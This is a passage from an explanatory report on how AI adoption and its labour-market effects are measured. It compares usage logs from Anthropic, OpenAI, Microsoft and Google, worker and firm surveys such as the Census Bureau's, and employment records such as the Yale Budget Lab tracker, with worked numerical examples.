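In all of these editions, Anthropic had to infer people's work from their conversations. In April 2026 it began surveying a random sample of Claude users about their work. It linked their answers to their logs from mid-May to early June, using up to 20 randomly chosen sessions per person. About 9,700 respondents remained after Anthropic removed those with fewer than five sessions.

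The link shows a large difference between people's jobs and the tasks in their logs. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for work other than managing, such as writing or analysis. Someone with only the logs might therefore underestimate how much managers use Claude.

Respondents also estimated what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. They chose one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", and Anthropic used the midpoint of each band to calculate averages. The averages were higher in occupations with higher observed exposure, Anthropic's measure of the tasks it already sees Claude doing. They were consistently above observed exposure and below the share of tasks a language model could do in theory.

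Part of the gap exists because few people do every task on their occupation's list. Suppose O*NET lists 20 tasks for a job, one worker does 10 of them, and AI could do five of those 10. The worker would report that AI could do 50% of their tasks. If Claude's logs contained only those five tasks, they would cover 25% of O*NET's list. The survey's respondents also use AI more than most people do.

The survey question asked what AI could do, so the responses do not establish Anthropic's conclusion that respondents use AI for more than its measure captures, though that conclusion may be true. For example, a secretary may believe that AI could handle every phone call and still answer them all personally.

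Nearly six in ten respondents chose a higher band for the following year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. The expected increase was about the same in highly exposed occupations as in others. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people expect AI to improve broadly. The coarse scale could also produce this pattern, since anyone who expects some progress is likely to choose the next band up.

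People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of tasks that AI could already do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, they more often mentioned judgment, building trust and managing people.

About 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. They worried more about others, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job. Those who handed whole tasks to Claude most often were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects, though enthusiasm for AI could explain both the habit and the optimism.

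These percentages do not represent workers in general, because about 30% of respondents had computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

### OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT

OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming published their first study of ChatGPT use in September 2025. It was the first paper with direct access to OpenAI's user data, while earlier estimates had relied on surveys, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's First Study On ChatGPT Usage*. The results looked very different from those for Claude. Writing was the most common use at work, and only about 4% of all messages concerned computer programming. About 73% of messages were not for work, a figure that FeedBagel's *ChatGPT adoption deepens and widens globally, OpenAI Signals data shows* also gives. Non-work use was growing faster than work use, according to a passage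 of the study quoted by DESIblitz.

OpenAI classifies individual messages, while Anthropic and Google mostly classify whole conversations. OpenAI records each message's topic and whether the user is asking, doing or expressing. The medical secretary is asking when she wants to know what an insurer's rejection code means, doing when she wants ChatGPT to write the appeal, and expressing when she complains about the insurer without wanting anything back. One conversation can contain all three, which a single label for the whole conversation would not show.

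OpenAI turned the study into a regular data series called Signals. The first release, OpenAI's *Signals data* (2026), appeared on 20 February 2026 with data to the end of 2025. By late October, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covered July 2024 to September 2026. The monthly data include the share of messages for each of O*NET's intermediate work activities, which are broader than its task statements. Anyone may reuse and adapt the data with attribution (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *Download data and methodology*, 2026).

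The series covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. Because it excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the series probably underrepresents business and technical use, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI publishes separate data on organisations.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a 0.1% sample of new users over time. Six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of use, out of a possible 53. The growth in messages is more informative, because the number of uses tried is a running total and can't fall, even if someone tries translation once and never again.

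OpenAI has also studied whether people use ChatGPT for work outside their own occupation. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8% of work messages concerned tasks that historically belonged to another occupation. Among messages specific to some occupation, the share was 43.5%. The two figures imply that about 39% of work messages are specific to an occupation and that the rest could come from almost any office job.

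Studying known users avoids some of this guesswork. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Because everyone in the sample is known to be a scientist, a student's question about cancer research cannot be counted as a scientist's work. However, the result describes only people who enrolled in that plan, and they may be keener on AI than their colleagues.

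### Microsoft's applicability score

Microsoft's researchers analysed about 200,000 anonymised conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's public chatbot, from January to September 2024. To find out where AI could be useful, they combined the conversations with estimates of how well Copilot did.

Microsoft's researchers matched each Copilot conversation to the O*NET work activities that described what the user was trying to do and, separately, to those that described what the AI did. If a secretary asks how to clear a paper jam, the user's activity is operating office equipment and Copilot's is teaching someone to use it. Recording only the user's activity would wrongly suggest that Copilot could operate the equipment itself, while recording only Copilot's would miss that it had helped with that work.

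An occupation's applicability score depends on whether people use Copilot often enough for the occupation's activities, how often Copilot completes them, and how much of each activity it can cover. In an invented example, a job consists of three equally important activities. Copilot completes 90% of requests to write letters and covers a substantial part of the activity in 60% of them, so letter writing scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. For scheduling, the figures are 70% and 40%, so it scores 0.28. Hardly anyone uses Copilot for greeting visitors, so that activity scores 0. The job's score is the average of the three, about 0.27.

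The method improves on a simple count of conversations, because frequent but unsuccessful use adds little to the score. The most common and most successful activities involved creating, processing and communicating information. Most occupations include some of that work, so the researchers found AI applicable across many sectors.

The score is still closer to a measure of exposure than of adoption, because an occupation could score highly even if nobody in it had used Copilot. Many occupations share the same activities, so when students or marketers successfully use Copilot to write letters, the score for medical secretaries rises too.

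### The four projects compared

The table uses the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index and the October 2026 release of OpenAI's Signals.

| | ATLAS (Google) | Economic Index (Anthropic) | Signals (OpenAI) | Copilot study (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Gemini App, AI Mode, free Gemini API | Claude chat, Cowork, Claude Code, Anthropic's own API | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Bing Copilot |
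| Sample | About 15 million interactions | A slice of every day's conversations | A sample of messages | About 200,000 conversations |
| Dates | 6–19 April 2026 | Spring 2026, including April and May | July 2024 to September 2026 | January to September 2024 |
| Unit | Conversation, or one API request | Conversation or session, or one API record | Message | Conversation |
| Classification | Clusters matched to O*NET tasks or time-use activities | O*NET tasks, groups of similar requests, type of output | Topic; asking, doing or expressing; O*NET activities | O*NET activities of the user and of the AI |
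| Purpose split | Work or non-work | Work, personal or coursework | Work or non-work | None |
| Published data | Interactive charts | Monthly totals by product | Downloadable files, free to reuse | Scores by occupation |

Anthropic usually reports use of its chat products and its API separately. This gives no single figure for all Claude use, but it avoids mixing units, as ATLAS's combined results do.

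### Why coding leads in one log and personal use in another

The first Claude report assigned 37.2% of conversations to computer and mathematical occupations, while programming made up about 4% of ChatGPT messages. Part of the gap comes from the different denominators. Anthropic tried to remove conversations unrelated to any occupation, but OpenAI's 4% is a share of all messages, including the 73% that were not for work. Even if every programming message was for work, programming would make up only about 15% of work messages (4 ÷ 27), which would close about a third of the gap. Anthropic's category is also wider than programming, since it includes jobs such as network design and data science.

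OpenAI's choice to count messages probably does not explain the rest. Counting messages gives longer conversations more weight. If ten coding conversations have 20 messages each and 30 recipe conversations have two each, coding makes up 25% of the conversations but 77% of the messages. So if coding conversations are longer than average, counting conversations instead would make ChatGPT's coding share even lower.

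Differences between the products' users are a more likely explanation. Anthropic says Claude's early adopters were highly technical, and its survey respondents were mostly men, nearly a third of them in computing. ChatGPT has a broader range of users, and OpenAI reports that people with typically feminine names now account for most of its use. The two samples are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's includes only regular users who agreed to answer a survey, but the difference is too large to be explained by that alone.

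The choice of which products to measure matters more as coding moves from chat to other tools. Anthropic reports that in November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations but 46% of API traffic. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small API requests, each with its own task label, so coding's share of API traffic can grow faster than the amount of programming. OpenAI leaves out Codex, so if a programmer switches to it from ChatGPT, the coding measured in Signals falls even if the programmer codes with AI more than before.

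Writing also appears to be a smaller share of use when use is sorted by occupation instead of topic. OpenAI's writing topic can include a sales e-mail, a school newsletter and a legal letter, which O*NET assigns to sales, education and law. Programming stands out in a list of occupations because most of it falls in one occupational group. When Handa and colleagues sorted Claude use by kind of task instead, software development and writing together made up nearly half of it.

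The share of personal use also depends on the product. Personal use accounts for a large majority of conversations in Google's chat products, which are free and built into a search engine. On Claude.ai, it accounted for 42% of conversations in February 2026, up 7 percentage points in three months. Anthropic found that the share rose partly because many of the newest users had come for sports scores, product comparisons and help around the house.

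## Measuring by asking: surveys of workers and firms

Each company's log covers only its own customers, so measured AI use depends on which log is used. Survey researchers instead sample a population, such as American workers aged 18 to 64, and ask about AI from any provider. They count a medical secretary who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini as one user, and they still count a colleague who uses neither as a worker.

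The main reason to run a survey is to include people who never use AI. They don't appear in usage logs, so logs alone cannot give an adoption rate. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, point out that worker surveys observe both users and non-users within a defined population. Respondents also name their own occupations, so researchers don't have to infer them from conversations.

### How the Real-Time Population Survey measures tasks

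Bick and colleagues take their adoption rates from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. They added questions about generative AI in August 2024 and questions about individual tasks a year later. Their task results combine four rounds, from August 2025 to May 2026.

O*NET has about 2,000 Detailed Work Activities, too many to show each respondent, so the researchers narrow them down by occupation. Respondents first type their job title, and about 40% pick one of the suggestions, which are drawn from over 40,000 titles. Most of the others choose from the five official occupations that best match their title and industry. Roughly 4% of workers reject all five and are left out of the analysis.

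The respondent then sees the ten most important activities for that occupation. O*NET rates the importance of task statements but not of these broader activities, so Bick and colleagues give each activity the average rating of the tasks it covers. The respondent ticks the activities that are part of the job, 4.7 on average. Anyone who uses generative AI at work then ticks the ones they regularly use it for.

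The AI questions begin with a definition of generative AI as technology that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Follow-up questions cover which products people use, how many hours they use them, and how much time they think AI saves them.

Suppose 200 medical secretaries take part in a survey. Of these, 160 schedule appointments, and 16 of the 160 use AI for it, so the adoption rate for scheduling is 16 ÷ 160 = 10%. The 40 who don't schedule appointments are left out of the calculation. Another task, writing letters, is done by 150 secretaries, 30 of them with AI (20%), and 120 complete claim forms, 18 of them with AI (15%). The rate for the occupation is the share of all 200 who use AI for their job. If everyone who uses AI for scheduling or claim forms also uses it for letters, that could be as few as 30 secretaries,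 or 15%. If nobody uses AI for more than one of these tasks, it is 64 secretaries, or 32%, which is higher than the rate for any single task.

The published task rates combine everyone who does an activity, whatever their occupation. The published rate for medical secretaries themselves is 16.8%, far below what their exposure score predicts.

The respondents come from a commercial online panel and earn between $1.65 and $2.75 per survey. Bick and colleagues weight the answers so that the sample matches official statistics on characteristics including age, education, income, employment and broad occupation. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, and people who fill in online surveys for money may be more comfortable with AI than other people. The best evidence against this bias is that the survey's figures for ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that recruited people by postal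 address and included households without internet access.

### Wide use, but seldom by everyone

In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 62% of adults aged 18 to 64 used it at work or elsewhere. The share of workers using it for their jobs has risen since August 2024, but average weekly hours of use among them have stayed flat, so growth at work has come more from new users than from heavier use.

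Rates for particular occupations and tasks vary enormously:

| | Occupation | Workers who use AI | Task | Workers who use AI for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% | Reading documents for technical details | 61.3% |
| | Information security analysts | 85.4% | Writing research reports | 60.7% |
| | Network and computer systems administrators | 82.4% | Designing integrated computer systems | 59.5% |
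| Lowest | Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4% | Collecting biological specimens from patients | 0% |
| | Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | Driving trucks or other vehicles | 0% |
| | Animal caretakers | 5.3% | Presenting menus to customers | 0% |

Chief executives (79.7%) and public relations specialists (80.4%) rank close to programmers, so the top of the list includes jobs outside computing. Most of the lowest rates belong to physical or face-to-face work, but receptionists also spend much of their day passing on information, which AI can do.

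More than 80% of occupations and about 40% of tasks have an AI adoption rate above 20%, but no task exceeds 70%. Bick and colleagues describe this use as "widespread but shallow" because fewer than half of workers use AI in most occupations and tasks. The description fits tasks much better than occupations. Only 2.8% of tasks have an adoption rate above 50%, while about 40% of American workers are in occupations where most people use AI.

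These rates account for people who do a task without AI, unlike ATLAS's task saturation. They are averages over nine months in which adoption grew, so they probably understate use at the end of the period.

### Why colleagues with the same job differ

Some people use AI for much of their work, while others with similar duties use it for almost nothing. Bick and colleagues found that the task a worker is doing accounts for about 11% of the variation in whether the worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises the figure to 13%, and adding the worker's identity raises it to 44%.

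One explanation is that workers learn by using AI. A secretary who has worked out how to get a usable letter from ChatGPT may find it easy to try a claim form next. Consistent with this, workers who were already using AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, where the average is 4.7 tasks. But people who like AI tend to start early and use it widely, which would produce the same gap without any learning.

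To separate the two, Bick and colleagues predict a worker's use of AI on their other tasks from how often other people use AI for those tasks. A secretary whose other duties include writing reports gets a higher prediction than one whose other duties are greeting visitors, regardless of how keen either is on AI. With this method, a 10-percentage-point rise in AI use on a worker's other tasks goes with a rise of 5.4 to 7 points on the task being studied.

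The method works only if workers who like AI are not more likely to be given tasks that suit it, but in many offices they probably are more likely to get the data analysis. Comparing only people in the same detailed occupation would help, but their task lists are too similar to give a reliable estimate. The result is reasonable evidence that experience with AI on one task leads people to use it on others. If so, adoption would keep rising for a while even if AI stopped improving.

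### Surveys of firms

Employers can report things that workers may not know, such as whether the billing software uses AI. The largest American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which represents all US businesses with employees except farms, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026). According to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the sample contains 1.2 million businesses. The bureau surveys a different 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business takes part once every twelve weeks.

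Two consecutive figures therefore come from different businesses, and small changes between them mean little. For example, the rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in early February 2026 and had recovered a month later. An average of six consecutive surveys covers the whole sample once.

In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of businesses used AI, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of Census figures from the consultancy Kent Applied. Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison's average of the six surveys to early October was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine, and 23.3% for those with one to four.

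Businesses also predict their own adoption well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) found that firms' plans in the winter of 2025–26 implied an adoption rate of 22% within six months. The rate in July was between 21.5% and 21.8%. Respondents evidently understand the question in much the same way from one survey to the next, though they may not understand it as the Census Bureau intends.

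A survey of executives found much higher rates of AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 78% of firms used AI in the United States, 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The average of 69% weights each country by its number of responses, most of which came from British and German firms.

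Executives selected the technologies their firms were using from a list that included text generation, visual content creation, two kinds of machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Text generation was the most common, used by 41% of firms across the four countries. Robotics was used by 9% and autonomous vehicles by 3%.

The main reason to trust these answers is who gives them. Three central banks and an Australian university run the surveys, and in the American and British ones the organisers recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and do not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups were impostors. People have less reason to lie about their jobs to qualify for a survey like Bick and colleagues', which is open to almost any adult of working age. Results from the executive panels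 have also closely matched official output and employment figures for ten years in the United States and Britain. That makes a badly unrepresentative sample less likely, though a firm can report its sales accurately and still be vague about AI.

### How the Census Bureau changed its question

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A clinic that used AI only to write letters to insurers could reasonably have answered no, since its service is treating patients. The underlying problem, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, is that businesses "use AI" in quite different senses. One may need it to make what it sells, while another uses it only to automate customer service.

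Under that wording, the rate rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to about 10% in September 2025. In November the bureau replaced the phrase with "any of its business functions", and the first survey with the new wording put the rate at 17.3%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by Bick and co-authors, attributes the jump to use in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had missed. A real increase of that size within a few weeks is hard to believe, because the rate then took ten months to rise another seven points.

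When the two series are joined, adoption appears to rise from 10% to 25% in little more than a year, but nearly half of that increase coincided with the switch to the new wording.

The reworded question may still miss many firms that use AI. The European Union's statistical office shows firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them, for any purpose. About five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it for production. The St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the American production figure of 7% in early 2025 and predicted that 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose, twice what the reworded question found later that year. Its economists suspect that a list of technologies reminds firms of uses that a single general question does not, and more detailed Census questions have also produced higher rates. But the same calculation predicts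 45% for October 2025, which is so far above what the reworded question found that the European ratio may not apply to the United States.

A second rewording followed for political reasons. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Since 19 October the Census Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". At the same time, it changed the examples from mostly technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to uses, such as data analysis, coding and customer service.

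The share answering yes has hardly moved so far, from 24.6% in the last survey with the old name to 24.2% and then 25.0% in the next two. Over the previous eleven months it had risen by about 0.3 points per survey, a pace that would have brought it to 25.2%. However, more businesses now answer that they do not know, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Even before the change, about 9% of health care and social assistance businesses had answered neither yes nor no. These businesses stay in the denominator, so every AI user that switches from "yes" to "do not know" lowers the measured rate. It will be too early to rule out an effect until January 2027, when the whole sample will have seen the new name.

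### Why American rates range from 18% to 78%

Published estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, as Yotzov and colleagues note. Some of that spread is real change, because the studies date from different years. In Britain alone, the executive survey rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and the following winter. But the American figures below are only a few months apart:

| Source | What counts as use | Period | Rate |
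|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, share of firms | Any business function, last two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same | The same | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, share of workers | Generative AI for one's own job, no set period | May 2026 | 45% |
| Executive survey, share of firms | Any technology on a list, currently | November 2025 | 78% |

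The difference between the first two rows is purely arithmetical. Suppose one firm has 910 employees, nine others have ten each, and only the large firm uses AI. The adoption rate is 10% of firms, but 91% when weighted by employment, because 910 of the 1,000 employees work for a firm that uses AI. If 30% of the large firm's staff use AI, the rate for workers is 27%.

For two years, researchers puzzled over why 35% to 40% of American workers reported using AI when only 5% to 7% of firms did. The St. Louis Fed concludes that the narrow question the Census Bureau asked firms accounts for most of that gap. A higher rate among workers than among firms does not show that employees are using AI without their employers' knowledge, although some surely do.

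Its economists also attribute much of the executive survey's higher rate to weighting, but weighting cannot explain all of it, since the employment-weighted Census rate for about the same months is 32%, less than half of 78%. Firm size is not enough to explain the gap either. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees said they used AI the following spring. The executive survey's list of technologies probably matters more. A finance director who would not say that the firm "uses AI" may still tick text generation because a few people in marketing use ChatGPT. The Census Bureau's time limit would also widen the gap, since a firm that last used AI a month ago should answer no to the Census Bureau but can still tell the executive survey that it uses AI.

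The 78% is best read as the share of firms where a senior manager knows of any AI use. The Census rate is closer to the share of firms that would say they use AI, and it is most useful for tracking change over periods when the survey wording stayed the same.

### What respondents forget, misunderstand or cannot report

Survey answers depend on memory and on how people read the question. Bick and colleagues ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" without specifying a time period, and then ask about tasks for which people use it "regularly". A secretary who asked ChatGPT for help twice last spring could answer yes or no. Surveys of firms are harder to answer accurately because one person has to answer for everybody. Yotzov and colleagues therefore consider executives' reports of their own use less prone to error than their reports about the firm. About 72% of the executives reported using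 AI themselves in a typical week, and average use across all executives, including non-users, was 1.5 hours.

People also have different ideas of what AI is, and surveys define it differently. A clinic's phone system that recognises callers' speech fits the Census Bureau's earlier example of voice recognition, but it fits Bick and colleagues' definition of generative AI only if it also produces something in response to prompts. Many people will not think of the writing suggestions in their e-mail program as AI. Because of such unnoticed use, Bick and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound, but that holds only if few respondents exaggerate their use.

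Occupations and tasks that rank high in one round of the survey tend to rank high in the next, with correlations of about 0.8 for occupations and about 0.75 for tasks. This is some reassurance, because random guessing would not produce such a pattern. But a misunderstanding shared by people in the same job would recur in every round.

Small samples are a more serious limit for detailed occupations. Even with about 14,000 employed people across the four rounds, a small occupation may have only about a dozen respondents. Bick and colleagues leave out occupations and tasks with fewer than 20 observations, but that threshold is still low. If none of 20 people use AI for a task, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, so a zero in the table of tasks doesn't mean that nobody uses AI for that task.

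Some of the high rates also look doubtful. The survey puts AI use at 61% among construction equipment operators and 49% among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, compared with 10% among painters. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers in some of the occupations with unexpectedly high use have more freedom to decide how they work. A few unusual respondents could also have produced these results, and the most surprising rates in a long list are the most likely to be flukes.

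Because the survey shows only ten activities, it also misses some uses of AI at the task level. If a secretary uses AI for an activity that isn't shown, she counts as a user in her occupation's rate, but her use appears under no task. Bick and colleagues checked whether the ten-activity limit distorts the overall mix of work. They compared each activity's share in their survey with the share it would have if every worker did everything O*NET lists for their occupation, and found a correlation of 0.88.

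This check cannot detect work that O*NET does not list, because both sides of the comparison use the same list. A secretary who now spends her mornings correcting letters drafted by AI would not find that task among her ten activities. She might tick letter writing, or nothing, and either way the survey would miss a task that exists only because of AI.

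## Measuring from employment records

Researchers studying AI's effect on jobs often track hiring, pay and employment over time, and use AI measures only to sort occupations into more and less exposed groups. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, employment in the more exposed group should eventually fall relative to the rest. A survey of how many medical secretaries use AI would not show whether clinics employ fewer of them as a result.

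### The case for starting with outcomes

Employment records reflect the combined effects of every company's AI products, and they include people who lose work to AI without using it. Suppose a clinic sends its insurance claims to a billing company that processes them with AI, and then doesn't replace a secretary who retires. The lost job would appear only in employment records, because her colleagues could truthfully say in a survey that they don't use AI, and any trace in a usage log would look like a billing clerk's work.

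These figures also go back decades, so researchers can compare the years since ChatGPT's launch with the years when computers and the internet spread. But they contain no information about AI. A researcher who sees that clinics employ fewer secretaries has to work out the reason from other evidence.

### How the sources compare

*What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) and *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag) review the American sources. No official source combines a large sample, a short delay and detailed occupational categories.

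| Source | Who it covers | Delay | Occupational detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | More than 65,000 households | Monthly, within weeks | Detailed, but with few people per occupation |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Employees of non-farm businesses | Annual, out the following spring | Detailed, by industry and place |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Employees in state unemployment insurance systems | Four to nine months | None |
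| Payroll processors | Employees of the processor's customers | Short, but up to the company | Detailed, with workers' ages |
| Online job postings | Advertised vacancies | As little as a day | Detailed, taken from the advertisement |
| Danish registers matched to a survey | 25,000 workers | Depends on the survey | 11 exposed occupations |

The Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, is fast but includes few people in any one occupation. Suppose it covers 60,000 employed people in a month. It would include about 120 people from an occupation that employs one in 500 workers. If a tenth of them were aged 22 to 25, that group would have 12 people, and one lost job would make its employment appear to fall by 8%. Goldschlag considers the survey unsuitable for studying groups such as young programmers. In a 2025 post for the Stanford Digital Economy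 Lab, a co-author of a well-known payroll study recalls finding little sign of AI's effects in this survey at first, and calls the evidence on young workers at that time weak at best.

The annual wage statistics come from employers and break occupations down by industry and place, but yearly figures can't show when a change began. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators come from the wage records that employers send to state agencies. The Census Bureau links these records to individual workers, so researchers can follow someone who loses a job into the next one. The records include the industry but not the occupation, so they could show that clinic employment fell but not whether secretaries or nurses had left. The data also arrive with a delay, which Beech puts at four to six months and Goldschlag at about nine months.

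Payroll processors run other companies' payrolls, and their records cover enough workers to study narrow groups. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include a dashboard, made with the processor ADP, that tracks employment by workers' age and their occupation's AI exposure. But ADP's customers aren't representative of all employers. If a clinic switches to another processor, its staff disappear from the records even though no one lost a job, so researchers have to separate changes in ADP's customer base from changes in employment. ADP could also stop sharing the data at any time.

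Job postings can show a change in demand before it affects employment. But they leave out jobs that employers fill through referrals or internal promotion, and they include some that employers never meant to fill. Beech cites a 2024 analysis that put these at 18% to 22% of online listings. Postings also fluctuate a lot. In the September edition of Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations was 29%, down from 40% in July. AI's effect on hiring is unlikely to have shrunk by a quarter in two months, so the gap probably reflects other things as well.

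Denmark's government keeps unusually complete records of its workers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces and matched their answers to official records of each person's hours and earnings. This let them compare people who used AI with people who did not, instead of assuming that AI affected everyone in an exposed occupation equally. They found no effect on hours or earnings. The method works less well for people whom firms never hired, because they have no job to be surveyed about.

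### The Yale Budget Lab's tracker

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses the Current Population Survey to track how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. In a Brookings article, the researchers behind the tracker write that if tools such as ChatGPT were automating jobs at scale, they would expect fewer people to work in the jobs most at risk.

They summarise the change with a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in occupations' shares of employment:

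D = ½ × Σ |share now − share at the start|

In an invented economy with three occupations, the calculation looks like this:

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share now | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| Nurses | 50% | 51% | 1 point |
| Programmers | 20% | 23% | 3 points |

The changes add up to 8 percentage points. The index is half that, 4%, because a worker who changes occupation lowers one share and raises another. At least 4% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

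The Lab's first study, from October 2025, found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, the researchers said the difference was not large and began before AI was in wide use at work. A Lab report that Fortune (2026) covered in early February also found "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level". In a spring 2026 essay for Brookings, the economist Jed Kolko writes that over three years the mix changed at about the same pace as it did after 1984, when computers began to spread commercially, and after 1996, when the internet did. He adds that the pace did not increase after ChatGPT's release.

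This is good evidence against a sudden, economy-wide reshuffling of jobs. Random sampling errors in the shares add to the index whether they are positive or negative, so the true change is probably smaller than the measured one, which makes the evidence a little stronger.

The index is much less sensitive to smaller losses. If an occupation with 0.5% of all workers lost half of them to other occupations, the index would rise by only about 0.25 points. It would not rise at all if clinics stopped hiring young secretaries but kept enough older ones for the total to stay the same. It also would not rise if every occupation shrank by 10%, because each occupation's share would stay the same, although the unemployment rate would show those losses.

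Computers and the internet changed work over decades, so a similar pace in the first three years does not mean that AI's eventual effect will be equally gradual. Looking further back, Kolko finds that the occupational mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, though more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s. The pandemic fell within those five years, so AI is only one possible cause.

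### Is it too early to tell?

Kolko oversaw the Census Bureau as a Commerce Department official from 2022 to 2024. In his essay, he argues that claims of harm to particular groups of workers are premature because research on AI and jobs is at an early stage. His first reason is that some studies find that employment fell in exposed occupations, while others find no such pattern or date the decline to before ChatGPT. The choice of exposure measure can affect the results because several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. Exposed occupations may also differ from others in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can do the work from home, and how much they depend on immigrants.

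Kolko thinks even a solid result about the present would be weak evidence about the future, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology and AI keeps changing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a July interview, Kolko (2026) adds that published research often uses exposure scores older than the study.

Kolko also warns that researchers and journalists may exaggerate the threat because AI affects their own jobs, and that a chief executive would rather blame AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people. Researchers also tend to study whatever the available data cover. Most have asked how AI changes the demand for workers, and few have asked how it changes people's willingness to work. As an example of a technology that affected willingness to work, he cites the contraceptive pill, which transformed women's education and careers. He wants researchers to publish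 their exposure measures and classifications so that others can test and combine them.

Kolko's case for caution is convincing, but it applies equally to claims that AI has had no effect, because a survey too small to detect job losses among young programmers also cannot rule them out.

Other writers worry that conclusive evidence will come too late to be useful. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, reports that the economist Alex Imas wants a "Manhattan Project" to collect more economic data in real time. The delays justify the concern. Suppose clinics started replacing secretaries in January 2027. The monthly survey's January results would be available by February, but the survey would include too few secretaries to distinguish a decline from chance. Wage records for the first quarter would arrive between July and December, but they would not list occupations.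 The detailed count for 2027 would not appear until spring 2028.

A broad rise in unemployment would show up much sooner, since the official rate comes out every month. Figures on claims for unemployment benefits come out every week, although Beech cites estimates that in some years most unemployed people did not apply. Official statistics are therefore more likely to miss an early decline in a few occupations than to miss mass unemployment.

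Friedman, a blogger, makes a different objection to the Budget Lab's study, arguing that AI has already changed work in ways the official categories cannot show. This is plausible for tasks, because Autor and colleagues found that computers changed much of the work within occupations that kept the same name. It is less convincing for job losses, which should eventually appear in employment figures.

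Faster data would also not solve Kolko's main problem. Yank-Jacobs points out that monthly figures show what happened but not why, and the same would be true of weekly figures. Faster data would help governments support people who have lost their jobs, but to find out why the jobs were lost, researchers also need to know which employers adopted AI.

### The AI Workforce Research Hub

The US government has promised to collect some of that information. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analyses of AI's effect on the labour market and plan for different scenarios. The department intended to launch the hub in January 2026, according to the Department of Labor's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* (2025). In late April, an official still expected the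 launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

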